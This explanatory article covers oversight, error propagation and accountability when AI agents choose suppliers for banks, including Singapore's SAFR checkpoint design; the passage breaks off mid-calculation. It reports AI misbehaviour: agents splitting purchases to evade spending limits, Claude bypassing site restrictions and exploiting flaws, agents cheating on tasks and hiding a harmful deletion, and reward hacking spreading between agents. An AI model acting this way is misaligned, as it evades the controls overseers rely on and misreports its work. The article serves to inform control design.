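# AI agents that choose suppliers for banks: oversight, error and accountability

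## How a bank chooses a supplier, and what changes when an agent does the work

Procurement is the process by which a bank buys goods and services, from stating a need to signing and monitoring a contract. Banks use it to buy office cleaning as well as cloud computing, credit data and the software that checks payments for fraud. A missed cleaning does little harm, but if the fraud software fails, customers lose money and the bank is accountable, even though another firm wrote the code. Bankers call the risk of relying on an outside firm third-party risk. It is why a large purchase can occupy a dozen people for several months.

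Those people have traditionally passed the work from one to the next. One employee states the need, others read the bids, specialists check the bidders, and a manager approves the result. Banks are now starting to give parts of this process to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model (the technology behind ChatGPT) that plan steps, use tools and act towards a goal with little or no prompting between steps. A single agent could read every bid, check every bidder and recommend a winner in an afternoon. But in the slower process, whenever a file changed hands, someone who had not prepared it had a reason to look at it, and many of a bank's controls consist of little more than this second look.

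### A purchase from need to monitoring

In this invented example, a mid-sized bank needs an outside firm to screen its payments against sanctions lists, which name people and organisations that governments forbid it to deal with. Screening software compares the names in each payment with those on the lists and holds possible matches for staff to review. The bank expects to pay $3 million a year for three years. If it chooses badly, the software may miss listed names and let illegal payments through, or flag so many innocent names that staff can't keep up with checking them.

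The payments department starts by writing down what it needs, at what speed and volume. Finance confirms that the money is available, and a buyer in the procurement department asks whether the bank already pays for something similar. Sber2B, part of the Russian group Sber, says that purchasing managers spend 40% to 60% of their time clarifying requests and that each request goes through two to five rounds, according to CNews' *«Сбер2B» запустил ИИ-агента для закупок* (2026), a trade-press item on the company's new purchasing agent. Much of that time is surely wasted, but in some cases the buyer finds out that the department asked for the wrong thing.

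The buyer then turns the need into a request for proposals, a document that sets out what the bank wants and how it will score bids. In the invented case, the bank scores bids out of 100: 40 points for accurate matching of names, 30 for price, 20 for security and 10 for support. Half of the security points depend on the bidder having a current certificate from an outside auditor, showing that its information security meets a recognised standard. The buyer fixes these weights before any bid arrives so that nobody can change them later to favour a particular bidder. It also helps that the buyer, who will never use the software, has less reason than the payments staff to care who wins.

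Firms A, B, C and D submit bids. A procurement clerk logs the bids and checks that each is complete. Evaluators from payments, compliance and IT read them separately and write down provisional marks before they meet, because people who discuss bids before marking them tend to agree with whoever speaks first.

The bank then carries out due diligence, checking matters such as the supplier's finances, ownership, security and sanctions status before signing a contract. Some banks do this only for the leading one or two bidders. A credit analyst reads the accounts, a compliance officer traces the owners, and an information-security officer checks the security certificate itself for who issued it, which parts of the business it covers and when it expires. The information-security officer has probably not read the sales pitch and has no stake in the payments department's timetable.

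The evaluators and specialists bring their findings to a panel, which settles the scores. The buyer writes a recommendation, and the file goes to someone with the authority to commit $9 million, in this case the chief operating officer. After approval, lawyers negotiate the contract, and whoever signs it should first compare it with what the chief operating officer approved. The third-party risk team enters the firm in the supplier register, noting what it does, how seriously losing it would affect the bank and when its certificates expire. Accounts staff pay only suppliers listed there. For the next three years, the payments department monitors the service and the risk team repeats its checks at intervals.

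Real banks draw these boundaries less neatly. Wells Fargo's *Sourcing Consultant*, a job advertisement that closed in September 2026, assigns most of the chain to one employee, who sets the criteria for selecting suppliers, helps business groups evaluate bids, coordinates due diligence, and drafts and negotiates contracts. But the consultant works through other people at nearly every step, and the advertised duties do not include approving the purchase.

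### The rules behind the handoffs

Three older ideas explain why banks split the work up at all.

Segregation of duties is the rule that no single person or system may both propose and approve the same commitment. Its first purpose is to stop fraud. An employee who can choose a supplier, sign the contract and release the payments can send the bank's money to a cousin's company, but one who can do only one of these needs an accomplice. The rule also helps against honest mistakes, but only if the second person looks at the evidence, because a manager who reads only the first person's summary will approve the first person's error.

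Delegated authority is the written limit on what a person or system may decide or commit the bank to without further approval. In the invented bank, a department head may commit up to $500,000 and the chief operating officer up to $10 million. These limits apply to the contract's total value, $9 million rather than $3 million a year, because otherwise a buyer could stay under any limit by splitting a purchase. Agents need their own limits. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, says a bank should settle the limits of delegation beforehand, just as much as the agent's capabilities, along with the consequences of errors and who can intervene.

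Banks also divide their staff into three lines of defence. The business units that want a service own the risk that comes with it. The risk function, which includes compliance, writes the rules and challenges business units that want to take shortcuts. Internal audit is independent of both, reports to the board, and later tests whether they did their jobs. In the sanctions purchase, the payments and procurement staff belong to the business line, and the third-party risk team and the compliance officer belong to the risk function. Banks disagree about where information security belongs. A year later, an auditor may pick the file as part of a sample and ask why the bank chose this firm. The auditor will find most of the answer in what the teams sent one another, such as separate score sheets, a query about a date, and an email from the compliance officer asking for another document.

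### What makes a system an agent

Banks automated parts of purchasing long before language models existed. A fixed workflow program sends each request along a route that somebody set in advance. For example, a request over a certain amount goes to a particular manager, and a request with an empty field goes back to the sender. The program can also reject an expired certificate, but only after a person has read the certificate and typed in the expiry date.

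An employee can upload the certificate to a chatbot and ask whether it is still valid. The employee then decides whether to believe the answer, what to ask next and what to do.

With an agent, the employee sets a goal, such as evaluating four bids against a set of criteria and recommending one. The agent works out the steps itself instead of following a sequence written beforehand. It opens the bids, looks up the bidders' owners in a company register, checks the names against sanctions lists, fills in the score sheet and goes back to a bid when a figure is missing. The steps might differ for another set of bids.

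Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025) draw much the same boundary in *The Next Wave Arrives*, a market survey from the American nonprofit FinRegLab. The models that banks have long used to flag fraud or predict defaults perform a narrow task, such as producing a risk score, and always return the same output for the same input. Text-generating tools do a wider range of things but wait for a person's prompt, and their answers can vary between runs. Agentic systems pursue a high-level goal, possibly with no substantial human involvement once it is set. The survey adds that testing each component of such a system separately may not show how the components will behave together.

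A bank can mix these designs. 郑, in *7400万元采购、108条AI流水线 银行Agent进入批量生产阶段*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, quotes a bank's data architect who considers extracting contract terms easy to hand over. For a complicated process such as credit approval, the architect would put the model inside an existing workflow and control it with rules, permissions and points where people step in. A $9 million purchase looks more like credit approval than term extraction.

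The word "agent" does not reliably indicate which design a bank has. Quick and colleagues found that firms sometimes use it for assistants that give advice but cannot act, and they cite this loose vocabulary as one reason it is hard to tell how far adoption has gone.

### What banks are publicly known to run

BCG surveyed more than 200 technology and procurement leaders for a 2026 study and concluded that most enterprises were piloting agentic AI in technology purchasing or had already deployed it. McKinsey's *A new era for procurement in financial services* describes leading teams building AI into spending analysis, requests for proposals and supplier oversight. Both firms sell advice on using AI in procurement. BCG's respondents came from many industries, and the six uses it asked about, which ranged from finding vendors to monitoring their performance, did not include scoring bids. Most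 of the companies in the survey kept a person in control. As barriers, 71% of respondents cited trust in autonomous decisions and 53% cited accountability for what agents do.

In *An agentic bank?*, an October 2026 feature in the trade publication Risk.net, Alexander and Xiao advise scepticism about banks' adoption claims, because the industry has neither a clear definition nor a way to measure the return on the money spent. Bank employees also seem to have doubts. In *Agentic AI's generation gap*, the research firm Evident, which ranks banks on their use of AI, reports a study in which staff below vice-president level were only half as convinced as their bosses that their firm was ahead of its rivals in adopting AI. It is therefore safer to rely on what particular banks have described in some detail.

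Wells Fargo has announced an agent that helps employees find information in existing supplier contracts. *How Wells Fargo is using Google Cloud AI to empower its workforce* (Kerrins and Bhat, 2025), a joint post by executives of the bank and of Google Cloud, describes a custom agent that can search roughly 250,000 documents related to vendor agreements and find those with a given clause or payment term. (American Banker's *Wells Fargo plans to unleash Google's agentic AI bank-wide* gives that figure as a yearly volume, while the post gives no period.) Tracy Kerrins, who heads generative AI at the bank, gave American Banker the example of an employee looking for one customer-identification clause in an 80-page contract. The agent can do the reading, but a person still judges the result. In August 2025, Kerrins did not expect to deploy agents that work without human intervention any time soon.

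Purchasing agents at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, come closer to choosing the supplier. The bank's finance chief, Taras Skvortsov, described them at a forum in St Petersburg in June 2026, and Псковская Лента Новостей published the press service's account as *Сбер трансформирует закупочные процессы с помощью ИИ-агентов* (2026). One agent drafts purchase requests and checks the budget, which has cut the time to prepare a request from 60 minutes to five. Others write expert opinions for the commissions that run the bank's tenders, and compare prices with the bank's existing contracts and with market offers. Sberbank expects these tools to handle more than 10,000 questions a year, on purchases worth about 600 billion roubles. An expert opinion can sway a commission, but the account does not describe an agent making the decision.

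Sberbank uses the word "autonomous" for purchases of up to 500,000 roubles (several thousand dollars), which agents accompany from the request through the budget check to the full set of procurement documents. The bank sees potential for more than 5,000 such purchases a year. At the maximum price, 5,000 purchases would total 2.5 billion roubles, less than half a percent of the value of the purchases on which agents only write opinions. A number of the tools were still in limited pilots in June. Sberbank plans to introduce "digital commissions" later that would decide by themselves on conducting routine bulk purchases, but it is unclear from the bank's description whether they would also choose the winner. All of this information comes from the bank itself.

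Sberbank's leasing company has used an AI model to find the best supplier of goods for leasing and has processed more than 36,000 requests with it, according to CNews' *«СберЛизинг» обработал более 36 тыс. заявок с помощью ИИ-модели* (2026). The company calls this a model, not an agent. Finding a seller of equipment for a customer to lease is also a smaller matter than choosing a firm that the bank will depend on to meet its legal duties.

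Banks have gone further in linking tasks together outside procurement. Shanghai Pudong Development Bank reported 220 working agents and 108 "AI pipelines" in the first half of 2026. 郑 explains that machines in such a pipeline carry out several consecutive tasks and return the work to people when it requires judgement, authorisation or responsibility. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that BNY and DBS use back-office agents, and that both banks limit what the agents can do. At BNY, an agent can read a client's overnight email about an unsettled transfer and retrieve the records. Evident's *Why agentic is so hard* reports that BNY and Capital One keep people involved at every step. ING planned a mortgage project for 2026 in which agents would collect data and run credit checks while people continued to give personal advice, according to S&P Global (2025).

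None of these accounts describes a bank using an agent to score competing bids and pick the winner. This is only weak evidence that no bank does so, because banks have little reason to publicize their internal purchasing.

### The same purchase with one agent

Suppose the invented bank goes a step beyond what Sberbank has described and gives one agent the four bids, the scoring criteria, and access to company registers and a sanctions search. The agent reads the bids, does the due diligence, fills in the score sheet and writes the recommendation. People still state the need, approve the purchase, sign the contract and maintain the register.

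| Handoff | Control when people do the work | With one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Payments department to buyer | The buyer questions the need and fixes the weights before bids arrive | Stays |
| Buyer to evaluators | Several people read and mark each bid separately | Goes: one system marks all four |
| Evaluators to specialists | A specialist opens the bidder's own documents | Goes: the agent relies on its own reading |
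| Specialists to panel | The panel hears the specialists' doubts and can question them | Goes: the agent turns findings straight into points |
| Panel to approver | A person with authority reviews the recommendation | Stays, but everything in the file comes from the agent |
| Approver to lawyers and signatory | The signatory compares the contract with the approval | Stays |
| Signatory to register | The risk team records the supplier and its expiry dates | Stays, if the team goes back to the documents |

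Bidder B's security certificate expired two months before the bid deadline. The agent reads it as valid and gives B the 10 points for a current certificate. B finishes with 82 points, C with 78, D with 71 and A with 66. If the agent had read the date correctly, B would have scored 72 and C would have won. The recommendation sent to the chief operating officer names B, gives the scores and lists the certificate as valid.

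A person could have made the same mistake. People misread dates, and an evaluator on the fourth long bid of the day skims. An agent can read every page of every bid without tiring, and it may well make fewer mistakes per document than the staff it replaces. Handoffs also cause errors, when someone retypes a figure wrongly or each desk assumes that another has checked. An agent may also save a lot of time. Sber2B expects its agent, which analyses purchase requests and drafts specifications, to cut the preparation of a purchase from a month to a day.

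There are now fewer separate readings. Under the old arrangement, the clerk who checked the bids for completeness and the information-security officer, whose job was to look for the date, both had B's certificate in front of them, and either could have stopped the file. Now the agent reads the certificate once, and the due-diligence summary, the score and the recommendation are all based on that reading.

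On paper the bank still segregates duties, because the agent proposes and the chief operating officer approves. The agent has weakened the lines of defence more, because it now does both the evaluators' work, which belonged to the business, and the compliance officer's work, which belonged to the risk function and existed partly to challenge the evaluators. The bank could put the information-security officer back between the agent and the score sheet, which would add a day or two. Otherwise, the first person to examine the choice of B is the executive with authority to commit the $9 million.

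## How much an agent may decide, and how the limit is enforced

The invented bank let its agent recommend a supplier and left the decision to the chief operating officer. It could have given the agent less authority, or much more, without changing the software. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, distinguishes four levels of authority: an agent may assist, recommend, act with approval or act autonomously. Han's examples come from lending, trading, compliance and similar financial work, but the levels fit purchasing well enough.

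| Level | Lending, in Han's examples | The sanctions-screening purchase | Who chooses the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieves credit data | Copies prices, owners and certificate dates from the four bids into one table | The panel and the chief operating officer |
| Recommend | Recommends terms | Scores the bids and names B | The chief operating officer, relying on the agent's file |
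| Act with approval | Issues terms that a person has approved | Sends B the award letter and issues the contract once the chief operating officer agrees | The chief operating officer, relying on the agent's file |
| Act autonomously | Approves, denies or prices the loan | Chooses B and awards the contract without asking anyone | The agent |

An agent that acts with approval leaves fewer people who could catch an error than one that only recommends. When an agent only recommends a supplier, people still write to the winner, draw up the contract and enter the firm in the supplier register, and any of them might notice that something is wrong. If the agent does this work, the chief operating officer's approval is the last human act before B has a contract.

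The bank is also accountable for more as the agent's level of autonomy rises. When a credit agent only summarises an applicant's file, a person still makes the lending decision. Han points out that if the bank lets the same agent refuse the loan, it must be able to explain the refusal, even if the model is the same.

These levels describe what an agent may do, but an agent with little authority can still have a lot of influence. Suppose the bank had only let its agent assist. The agent compiles the table and lists B's expired certificate as current, the panel gives B the 10 points, and B still beats C by 82 to 78. The lower level still helps somewhat, because panel members have to score the bids themselves and one of them may open the certificate.

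A bank can choose a different level for each task an agent does. In the sanctions purchase, it could let the agent ask bidders for missing pages without approval, limit it to recommendations when it scores the bids, require approval before it sends the award letter, and bar it from the supplier register. A written list like this is the agent's delegated authority, and it should be at least as specific as a department head's.

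Such a list goes out of date. Han argues that a firm should renew an agent's authority whenever there is a material change in the model, in the evidence the firm retains, or in the arrangement that determines which agents act, in what order and on what information. The companies that supply language models update them on their own schedules, so an agent that the bank approved in January may run on a different model in June without anyone at the bank changing a setting. Renewing the approval each time would be a nuisance, and a bank that has to do it several times a year will be tempted to renew it without a proper review.

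### When a recommendation amounts to a selection

Most banks would probably describe their purchasing agents as recommending. Whether that is true depends on what the approver can do with the recommendation.

If the agent sends the chief operating officer a shortlist with only B on it, the shortlist is formally a recommendation, but the agent has in effect selected the supplier. The chief operating officer can turn B down but cannot pick C instead, because the file contains nothing about C. Turning B down means reopening the evaluation and waiting some weeks for a service that the bank needs.

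The same shortlist could also have a legitimate explanation. The request for proposals might have required every bidder to cover a particular sanctions list, and perhaps A, C and D don't cover it. The buyer's rule would then have excluded them, and a clerk could confirm the three exclusions in a few minutes. The problem arises when the agent excludes bidders based on its own scores. A bank can guard against this by requiring the file to show the runner-up and the reason for each exclusion, in enough detail that the approver could choose a different bidder without restarting the selection. In the invented case, the file would show that C was four points behind B and that 10 of B's points rested on one certificate, which might well lead an executive to ask for the certificate.

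An agent's rankings are harder to judge when approvers never overturn them. Suppose the agent ranks the bidders in 200 purchases over a year, and the approvers accept its first choice every time. The agent may be good at the job, or the approvers may have stopped checking its rankings.

If the agent picked the wrong supplier in 5% of purchases and approvers caught half of those mistakes, they would overturn about one recommendation in 40. The chance of no reversals in 200 purchases would then be less than 1%. A run that long therefore suggests that either the agent errs much less often than 5% of the time or the approvers catch much less than half of its mistakes. The bank would learn very little from 20 purchases without a reversal, because at the same rates that would happen about 60% of the time.

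The bank can't tell from the number of reversals alone which explanation is right. It could have evaluators score a sample of the bids without seeing the agent's ranking, and then compare the results. If approvers routinely accept the agent's mistakes, the agent is acting autonomously, whatever the bank calls it, and the bank should set the agent's spending limit accordingly or fix the approval process. Autonomy may be acceptable for purchases such as printer paper. Sberbank's planned "digital commissions" for routine bulk purchases would at least be openly autonomous.

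### Keeping to the limit while breaking its purpose

Banks mostly define delegated authority as a spending limit, which is easy to get around by splitting a purchase into smaller orders. Suppose the invented bank lets its agent place orders of up to $500,000 without approval, the same limit as a department head's, and tells it to have sanctions screening running by the start of March. A three-year contract with B costs $9 million and needs approval from the chief operating officer, who is busy until April. B also sells the service monthly for $250,000, so the agent orders it one month at a time, starting in March. After three years, it has placed 36 orders, each for half its limit, for a total of $9 million.

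Buyers have long split purchases like this to stay under limits, usually knowing that they shouldn't. The agent can do it without a bad motive, because it has a goal and a deadline, and monthly orders are the quickest permitted route. A human buyer might also hesitate because a colleague in accounts would recognise the trick, or because the paperwork for 36 orders is tedious, but these considerations may not slow down an agent.

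The obvious fix is to apply the limit to everything the bank buys for the same need over the expected life of the service. If the bank keeps a running total for B, the March and April orders use up the $500,000 and the May order goes to a person. But someone has to define which orders count together. B might invoice through two subsidiaries, or two departments might each have an agent with its own running total. The bank therefore has to keep the total in a system that receives every order and groups suppliers by owner, rather than rely on an agent's record of its own spending.

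Spending can also exceed an approval limit when nobody has split a contract. Suppose the chief operating officer properly approves the $9 million contract, and the agent may then agree to changes of up to $100,000 each when payment volumes rise. Over three years it agrees to 15 changes of $90,000 each, all for sound reasons. They add $1.35 million and bring the total to $10.35 million, which is more than the chief operating officer has authority to approve. Human contract managers overspend in the same way, but usually slowly enough for someone to notice at a monthly budget meeting.

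Some commitments involve no spending. If the agent tells bidder B that it has won and bidder C that it has lost, the bank's lawyers start negotiating with a supplier that knows it has no rival left. A spending limit does not prevent this, so the agent's written authority also has to cover acts such as contacting bidders, disclosing scores and closing the competition.

Permissions can add up in the same way as payments. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a company can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity if it gives an AI system access to email, procurement, the accounting system and payments. Each permission might be reasonable by itself, but together they let a single system propose a purchase, place the order and pay the bill, which segregation of duties forbids. PYMNTS expects such combinations of permissions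 to be a bigger financial risk than agents making up numbers.

### Instructions, permissions and specifications

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its instructions, for example "never commit more than $500,000". An experiment by the security company Aikido gives a reason not to rely on this. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*, Aikido built an imitation gym-booking application with two security weaknesses, based on reports of what had happened to an Australian developer, Andrew Bird. It connected the application to Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, a program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. In nine of ten conversations, the model found and exploited a flaw.

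The test was small, used a model that newer ones have since replaced, and included weaknesses that Aikido planted on purpose, so it can't show how often agents would do this elsewhere. But booking a place at a gym is an ordinary errand, closer to office work than most security tests. TechRepublic concludes that organisations need controls on the agent's identity and on APIs (the interfaces programs use to send each other requests), as well as restrictions in the agent's instructions.

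Access permissions are the simplest such control. An agent without a login to the payments system can't pay anyone, whatever its instructions contain. Permissions can also stop an agent from issuing purchase orders altogether, but they usually can't allow sensible orders while blocking those that are part of a larger purchase split to stay under a spending limit.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes finer-grained limits for applications in which agents do the central work. The designer writes a specification that lists the agents, the tools, the data sources and the points where a person must give permission. It also defines a "behavioural envelope", the range of things the application may do. Separate software enforces the envelope, partly by standing between the agents and everything they interact with, so the limits don't depend on the agents restricting themselves.

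For the sanctions purchase, an envelope could let the agent read all four bids and search the company register, but block messages to bidders about the result until someone has approved the award. It could also prevent the agent from starting helper agents. Otherwise the agent might split the $9 million purchase among 18 helpers, each with its own $500,000 limit. Luo and Leon-Garcia give particular attention to this kind of change because agents in such applications may be able to rearrange the system while it runs. Their prototype demonstrates some of the core mechanisms, which suggests that the design can work but isn't evidence that a bank has tried it.

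### SAFR, a checkpoint before each action

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, published a design made specifically for finance, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). "Runtime" means the moment when an agent acts, as opposed to the testing beforehand. MAS developed SAFR with eight companies. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) lists them as Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

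SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Each proposed action comes with a governance envelope, a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. It covers one action, unlike Luo and Leon-Garcia's behavioural envelope, which sets limits for a whole application. *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, describes four components that work on this record.

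The component checks the agent's identity first, by tying the proposed action to a registered agent and verifying it against that agent's entry in the register. Treblle, which sells API management software, points out that if two agents, or an agent and a human developer, look identical in the bank's traffic, the bank can't use the register to tell them apart.

The controls repository holds the bank's own rules, drawn from law, company policy, product terms and the mandates that users give their agents. SAFR provides the repository but leaves its contents to the bank, so a $10 million limit would be in it only if somebody at the bank had entered it.

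The disposition engine compares the action with the relevant rules and arrives at one of four outcomes. Treblle mentions five factors for calibrating it, among them whether the action is reversible. An invented rulebook for the purchasing agent might produce these results:

| Outcome | What happens | Example from the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | The agent asks B for a missing page of its accounts |
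| Observe | The action goes ahead, but the system flags it for review | The agent gives all four bidders two more days |
| Escalate | The action waits for a person to approve it | The agent proposes to award B the $9 million contract |
| Deny | The action does not go ahead | The agent proposes to pay a firm that is not in the supplier register |

The audit log records each of these decisions, with the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome. The log is append-only (new entries do not overwrite old ones) and tamper-evident (any later alteration leaves a trace).

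To put the contract award through the checkpoint, the agent prepares a governance envelope proposing a three-year, $9 million contract with B. The envelope gives B's top score as the reason and includes the score sheet and due-diligence summary. The identity component confirms that the agent is the bank's registered purchasing agent, and the engine retrieves the rules on contract awards. Suppose these require a sanctions search on the supplier, a current security certificate and approval by someone with authority over the full value. The file shows a clean search and a valid certificate, but the agent has no authority to commit $9 million, so the engine escalates the proposal to the chief operating officer and the award waits. If the officer approves it, the award goes ahead and the log has a complete entry.

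The same engine could also stop the monthly orders if the rulebook included a cumulative limit. It would need the history of earlier orders, because a $250,000 order for May looks harmless by itself.

Banks can connect an agent to SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. With native integration, the agent itself produces a governance record before each action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the requests that an existing agent sends to other systems. A gateway suits an agent that the bank has bought from a vendor and can't rewrite. But an intercepted request might contain only a supplier number and an amount, without the reasons or evidence. A gateway on the contract system would also miss an email telling B that it had won. Native integration can supply the reasons, but it depends on the agent declaring what it is about to do. To be safe, the bank would configure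 its contract system to refuse any award that arrives without clearance from the checkpoint.

SAFR also has a gap that matters for purchasing. Fintech News Singapore reports that it targets agents that can act on their own, such as by initiating payments, submitting trades or approving credit, and not agents that only produce recommendations for people to review. If the invented agent's work ends when it delivers its file, it may never reach a checkpoint, even though the file largely determines who wins. Industry members have applied SAFR to payments and treasury work, wealth management and client engagement. The closest use to scoring bids is in wealth management, where Rajah & Tann Asia describe agents that review documents and write structured assessments within narrow tasks. A bank could apply SAFR to bid scoring in a similar way by treating the submission of a score sheet as an action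 that needs clearance.

SAFR is an industry model that banks can adapt but don't have to adopt. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't anticipate what future guidance will contain. Charltons Quantum's legal commentary *Singapore* nevertheless advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR, because earlier voluntary frameworks from MAS went on to shape its supervision. This is a plausible forecast. In August 2026, MAS was still finalising its separate guidelines on managing AI risk, which will also cover agents.

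### Whether a checkpoint can detect a false fact

The award to B passed the checkpoint because a registered agent proposed it, the file was complete, and an executive with enough authority approved it. The checkpoint worked as the bank had specified, but the bank still chose the wrong firm because the certificate had expired.

Charltons Quantum describe a SAFR checkpoint as the machine-speed equivalent of four-eyes approval, the banking practice in which a second person approves what the first has prepared. The comparison holds for authority, but a second person can also open the certificate, whereas a rule can check only the information the bank has arranged for it to receive.

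How much the checkpoint could catch depends on how the bank writes the rule. Suppose the bids closed on 30 June and B's certificate expired on 30 April. If the rule only requires the agent to mark the certificate as valid, the agent can do so by mistake and still pass the check. A better rule would require the agent to enter the expiry date and the engine to compare it with the closing date. Then, if the agent entered 30 April but wrongly concluded that the certificate was valid, the engine would stop the award. If the agent misread the expiry date as one after 30 June, the engine would not detect the error. To catch that mistake too, the engine would need to get the date from another source, such as the records of the auditor that issued the certificate.

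Treblle report that SAFR separates generic controls, such as authorisation checks and exposure limits, from controls specific to AI, such as checks on the quality of the evidence. The generic controls are deterministic, so they always return the same result for the same input. The AI-specific controls are often probabilistic, meaning that they estimate whether something is wrong and will sometimes miss it. For B's certificate, a second model might read the document and compare it with the agent's entry. This could well catch the error, unless the second model misreads the certificate for the same reason the agent did.

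Someone also has to anticipate which facts need this treatment. Writing a rule to check an expiry date is easy. It is much harder to write one that establishes whether B's software matches names as accurately as the bid claims, and 40 of the 100 points depend on that.

### How often agents exceed their limits

These controls would matter less if agents reliably stopped when they reached a limit. Two accounts from late 2026 bear on whether they do, one by an AI developer about its own models and one by an outside tester.

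Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that its Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal work. In one group of cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In another, it submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed in July and September. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal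 evaluations.

Two of these behaviours are easy to imagine in a purchasing department. An agent checking who owns B may find that a company register charges for the document it needs. It should ask for the money or report that it couldn't finish the check, and the bank would be embarrassed if the agent found a way around the charge instead. The shortened links resemble a split purchase, since the model got around a limit that was still in place. The company found these cases in its own testing and use, and a bank can't use them to estimate how many tasks an agent would complete properly for each one that goes wrong.

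The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched at the start of December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the test consists of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it counts as cheating. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

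The results varied widely by model. Gray Swan recorded cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the same test found rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A bank that buys a purchasing agent from a software vendor should find out which model it uses and whether the vendor can change the model without asking the bank.

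Multiplying these rates by a bank's number of purchases would overstate cheating if many of those purchases offered no opportunity to cheat, as may be the case, because every test scenario had to contain one. The rates are also averages. A model that cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, but a bank whose work resembled that one scenario would have a much bigger problem than the average suggests. Gray Swan's rates also cover only cheating, such as marking B's certificate as checked without opening it because the deadline is near, and not errors, such as opening the certificate and misreading the date.

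The rates may understate the problem. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about settings where more is. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 that lends this some support, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. This is a reason to prefer a model with a low rate, but it doesn't provide a cheating rate for a $9 million contract.

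The rates also come from agents tested individually, but banks are starting to link agents together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents, built on six leading models, that could cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the check had accepted the teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with no record of teammates' submissions, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

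Vaid's agents weren't buying anything, but a checkpoint like SAFR's is automated, and an agent can satisfy a rule that requires an expiry date by entering any date after 30 June. If one purchasing agent does this and the award goes through, every agent that can read the file has an example to copy. A bank that links its agents should test them together and keep the files of rejected proposals where other agents can't read them.

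## How one mistake passes through the later steps

The agent that recommended B got one date wrong. The mistake mattered because of error propagation, where one step's wrong output becomes the next step's input, so later steps go wrong even when they do their own work correctly. An employee who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot about whether B's certificate is valid still decides what to do with it, but when the agent handles the purchase, the answer goes directly into a compliance check, a score, a recommendation and eventually the supplier register.

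### From a wrong date to an approved supplier

Suppose B's certificate is a scanned page and the agent misreads one digit of the year. The certificate expired on 30 April, but the agent enters 30 April of the following year in its table of facts about the bids. The mistake is still easy to find at this point, because anyone who compares the table with the certificate will see two different dates.

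The agent then checks compliance. The bank requires a certificate that is current on 30 June, and the agent correctly compares that requirement with the date in its table and records a pass. A later reader who sees only "pass" has no date to check. The entry also looks like the result of checking the certificate, although the agent checked only its own table.

The pass earns B 10 points and brings its total to 82, and the total doesn't show which points came from the certificate. The agent then writes that B meets every security requirement and has the highest score. The chief operating officer reads this in a finished document, next to a due-diligence summary that also lists the certificate as valid. The score and the summary agree because both come from the same table, but an executive could easily take the agreement as confirmation.

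After the lawyers finish the contract, the risk team copies the expiry date from the file into the supplier register. The register should remind the team when a certificate runs out, but this reminder will now come next April, a year late. The mistake has therefore delayed the control most likely to catch it. If another department wants to buy from B in the autumn, its agent will find B listed in the bank's own records as an approved supplier with a current certificate, and may therefore not open the original.

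By then half a dozen entries support B's certificate, and all of them depend on one reading of one page. Correcting the date in the first table would have taken a minute, but correcting it now means reopening a signed $9 million contract.

An accounting test contains a similar case, in which two records agreed because both left out the same thing. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model Muse-Spark-1.1 reviewed an invented law firm's record of costs paid on behalf of clients. The firm's ledger and its accounting system both showed a balance of zero, and the model concluded that the accounts needed no correction. The balance was zero because the firm had wrongly booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as its own expense. The model had found the bills but never opened the document that set out how to treat them.

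### The arithmetic of twelve steps

Suppose the bank's agent handles 500 purchases a year, each with 12 steps, such as finding a document, copying a figure or applying a rule. Suppose also that each step is 99% reliable and that steps fail independently. The chance that all 12 go right is 0.99^12, or about 0.886, so about 11.4% of purchases, or 57 of the 500, would contain at least one error.

The bank adds a checker that reviews every finished file and catches 90% of the flawed ones. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, only about 6 flawed purchases remain.

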